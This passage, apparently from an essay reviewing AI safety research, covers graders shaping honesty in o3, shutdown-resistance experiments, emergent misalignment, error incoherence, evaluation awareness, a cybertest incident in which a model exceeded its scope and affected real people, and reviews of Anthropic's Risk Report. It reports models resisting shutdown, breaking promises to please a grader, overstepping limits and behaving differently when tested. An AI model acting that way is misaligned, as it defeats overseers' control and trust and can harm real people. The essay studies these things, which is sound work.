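In the programming tests, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during training, while the results of control contests between other parties, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb more from documents of any kind.

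The late version broke its promise about as often before the extra training as the 87% measured afterward, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. It became honest when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent.

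This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction. It does not show why the late version follows the grader. Approval might be its aim, or a means of protecting some other aim from further training, and the test result would be the same either way. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out unnoticed differences between the sets of documents, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they used. OpenAI's released version of o3 also had safety training, so the figures do not describe it.

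### Resistance to being shut down

An AI system that resists being switched off looks as if it has a drive to preserve itself. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, had models request maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut the machine down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

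According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But most of the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and nothing in the task would have done anyone significant harm.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Another Palisade report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes versions that told the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished. The strongest version added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it in OpenAI's models. Oddly, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

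Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models could not tell which instruction took precedence. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When instructed to allow the shutdown, Gemini complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. A fuller instruction gave the shutdown precedence over everything else and made clear that the model should still request the next problem. With that instruction, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

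Two more versions separated a drive to survive from a drive to finish the task. In one, the fuller instruction came with a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. In the other, the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers. A strong survival drive should have produced resistance in both, but Gemini always complied, and so did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. These results would also fit a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction outweighs.

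Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and agreed that the models were largely trying to finish the task. They added that in their own tests even the clearest instruction had not ended resistance in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own.

The two teams mostly agree about the cause but disagree about how reassuring it is. Some critics of the DeepMind work argued that Palisade had found what the worried side predicts. A system cannot finish any task once it is off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Nanda answered that a goal that comes from the instructions, and that one more sentence can overrule, is much less dangerous than one a system carries from task to task.

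Nanda is right about the difference, but the experiment cannot rule out that AI systems have the more dangerous kind of goal. To test for one, researchers would have to make shutdown conflict with a goal the model may have acquired in training, rather than with the task it had just been given.

### Broad effects of narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect nearly vanished when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code to use in a security class. Something about producing the flaws without telling the user therefore seems to have mattered, since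 the flaws alone did not cause the effect.

Researchers usually have a second AI model, the judge, score each answer, and they count answers on the wrong side of a threshold as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers from experiments of this kind in several ways. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned.

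They also asked how much of the effect any unusual training would produce. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on statements of unpopular taste in art and design, and separately on crude material about excrement. Neither set recommends harming anyone. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after the first set and 4.52% after the second. One possible reason is that training on odd material undoes part of a model's earlier safety training without giving it any new aim.

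Subtracting 5% from the 20% that Betley and colleagues found would be wrong, because the models, questions and judges differ. Their security-class control was also much closer to the original material than text about excrement is. The effect in GPT-4o therefore looks real. A rate of a few per cent in another model is weak evidence without a harmless comparison.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven. They could use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The bad examples were therefore not the only influence, and an average over eight questions depends on which eight are chosen. A hostile answer also shows only what the model writes when someone asks. A claim that the model has a hostile aim would need evidence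 that it works towards something across many steps.

### Steady pursuit or noise

A system that pursues a wrong goal should fail in the same direction again and again, while one that makes random mistakes should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which description fits better. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

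error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the correct one.

Some of their tasks involved repairing software, with automatic checks on the result. Score a passed check as 1 and a failed check as 0, and suppose that a model passes a particular check in a fraction p of its runs. Its average error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence is therefore

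p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

Incoherence is 0.1 for a model that fails the check in nine runs out of ten, and 0.9 for a model that fails in one.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more steps they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

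There is reason for caution about that forecast, because neither high variance nor high bias shows whether a system has a goal. A system that deliberately fails a check in one run out of ten has an incoherence of 0.9, even if every failure serves the same purpose. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has an incoherence of 0, but it may only have learned a wrong fact.

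However, long chains of reasoning do seem to add noise, and the main finding is not just a side effect of how often the models failed. When Hägele and colleagues divided the runs on each question at the median length, the short and long runs succeeded about equally often, but errors in the long runs were much more incoherent.

Their result is compatible with what Højmark and colleagues found, because a late version of o3 can lean towards whatever its grader rewards and still be erratic in how it gets there. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on badly specified rewards becomes relatively more important. The models they tested date from 2025, so someone would have to repeat the measurements to learn whether the trend holds for the much more capable systems of late 2026.

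### When the system recognises the test

Any conclusion about ordinary use drawn from these experiments assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. The comparable premise in Bell's theorem is measurement independence. Just as players who know the referee's questions in advance can win every round of the CHSH game, an AI system that recognises a test could behave well during it.

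Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it appeared in the experiments already described. When Gemini failed to comply with the instruction to allow a shutdown, its written reasoning usually raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences openly, some models treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user.

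Summerfield and colleagues objected in 2025 that the term was too strong. They criticised evidence that models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. This ability doesn't show that a model can detect when it is being tested itself, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes can't necessarily detect whether its own computer is indoors.

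More recently, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critical post by cheema (2026), reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

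The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the same audit result could fit very different rates of misbehaviour. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and the model always behaves well in the 43% where it recognises a test. If it recognises tests at random, the rate if it never recognised a test would be 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. If it recognises tests only when it would otherwise have misbehaved, that rate would be 44%. Physicists had the same problem with missing photons in Bell tests, where the number missing matters less than whether they resemble the detected ones.

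The 43% is uncertain because it depends on a judge, and Gupta and colleagues showed how much a rate can change when the judge does. They also tested probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes often raised false alarms over open sarcasm or a lie that the model was only translating. Anthropic's tools may be more reliable, but it would be worth checking them in the same way.

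An AI system can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

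Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour in a suspected test deserves less weight, for the same reason that a chatbot's friendliness does.

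The analogy with measurement independence is limited. No experiment has given any sign that photons are correlated with the settings, so rejecting the Bell tests on that ground requires an extraordinary assumption. Someone who distrusts an AI safety test, however, can cite the 43% as evidence. Unlike a photon, an AI system may also have a motive, because a system trained to score well may do better by looking safe.

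AI researchers cannot copy the physicists' remedy. Physicists can use light from a quasar to set the angle of a polariser, but a test of an AI system differs from real use in its content, so choosing among tests at random does not remove the clues that the system is being tested. Testers cannot remove every difference, because that would mean giving the model a real chance to cause a disaster.

Unlike physicists, who cannot change λ, AI researchers can change what a model has learned about its situation and measure the effect. Højmark and colleagues did this for the grader's preferences, and suggest that the same method could help with other traits that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure.

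### A finding of low risk

Claims that an AI system is safe need the same scrutiny as claims that it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed. Others concern the safeguards that would limit the damage.

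When the argument is written out like this, a critic can say which premise she doubts. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and a model's abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

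They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which is the more serious criticism. If the methods would have produced much the same report about a misaligned model, the report is little evidence of whether the model is aligned, just as a measurement at 0° cannot distinguish Bell's local model from quantum mechanics. The conclusion that the risk was low can still be correct, because it rests on what the models were able to do. But that support weakens as models become more capable, and the claim about motives has to be tested some other way.

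Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their assessment as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and its comments did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

METR received extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review was about ability, specifically how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July. But it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not be more definite, even with a threshold fixed beforehand and access to the company's own data.
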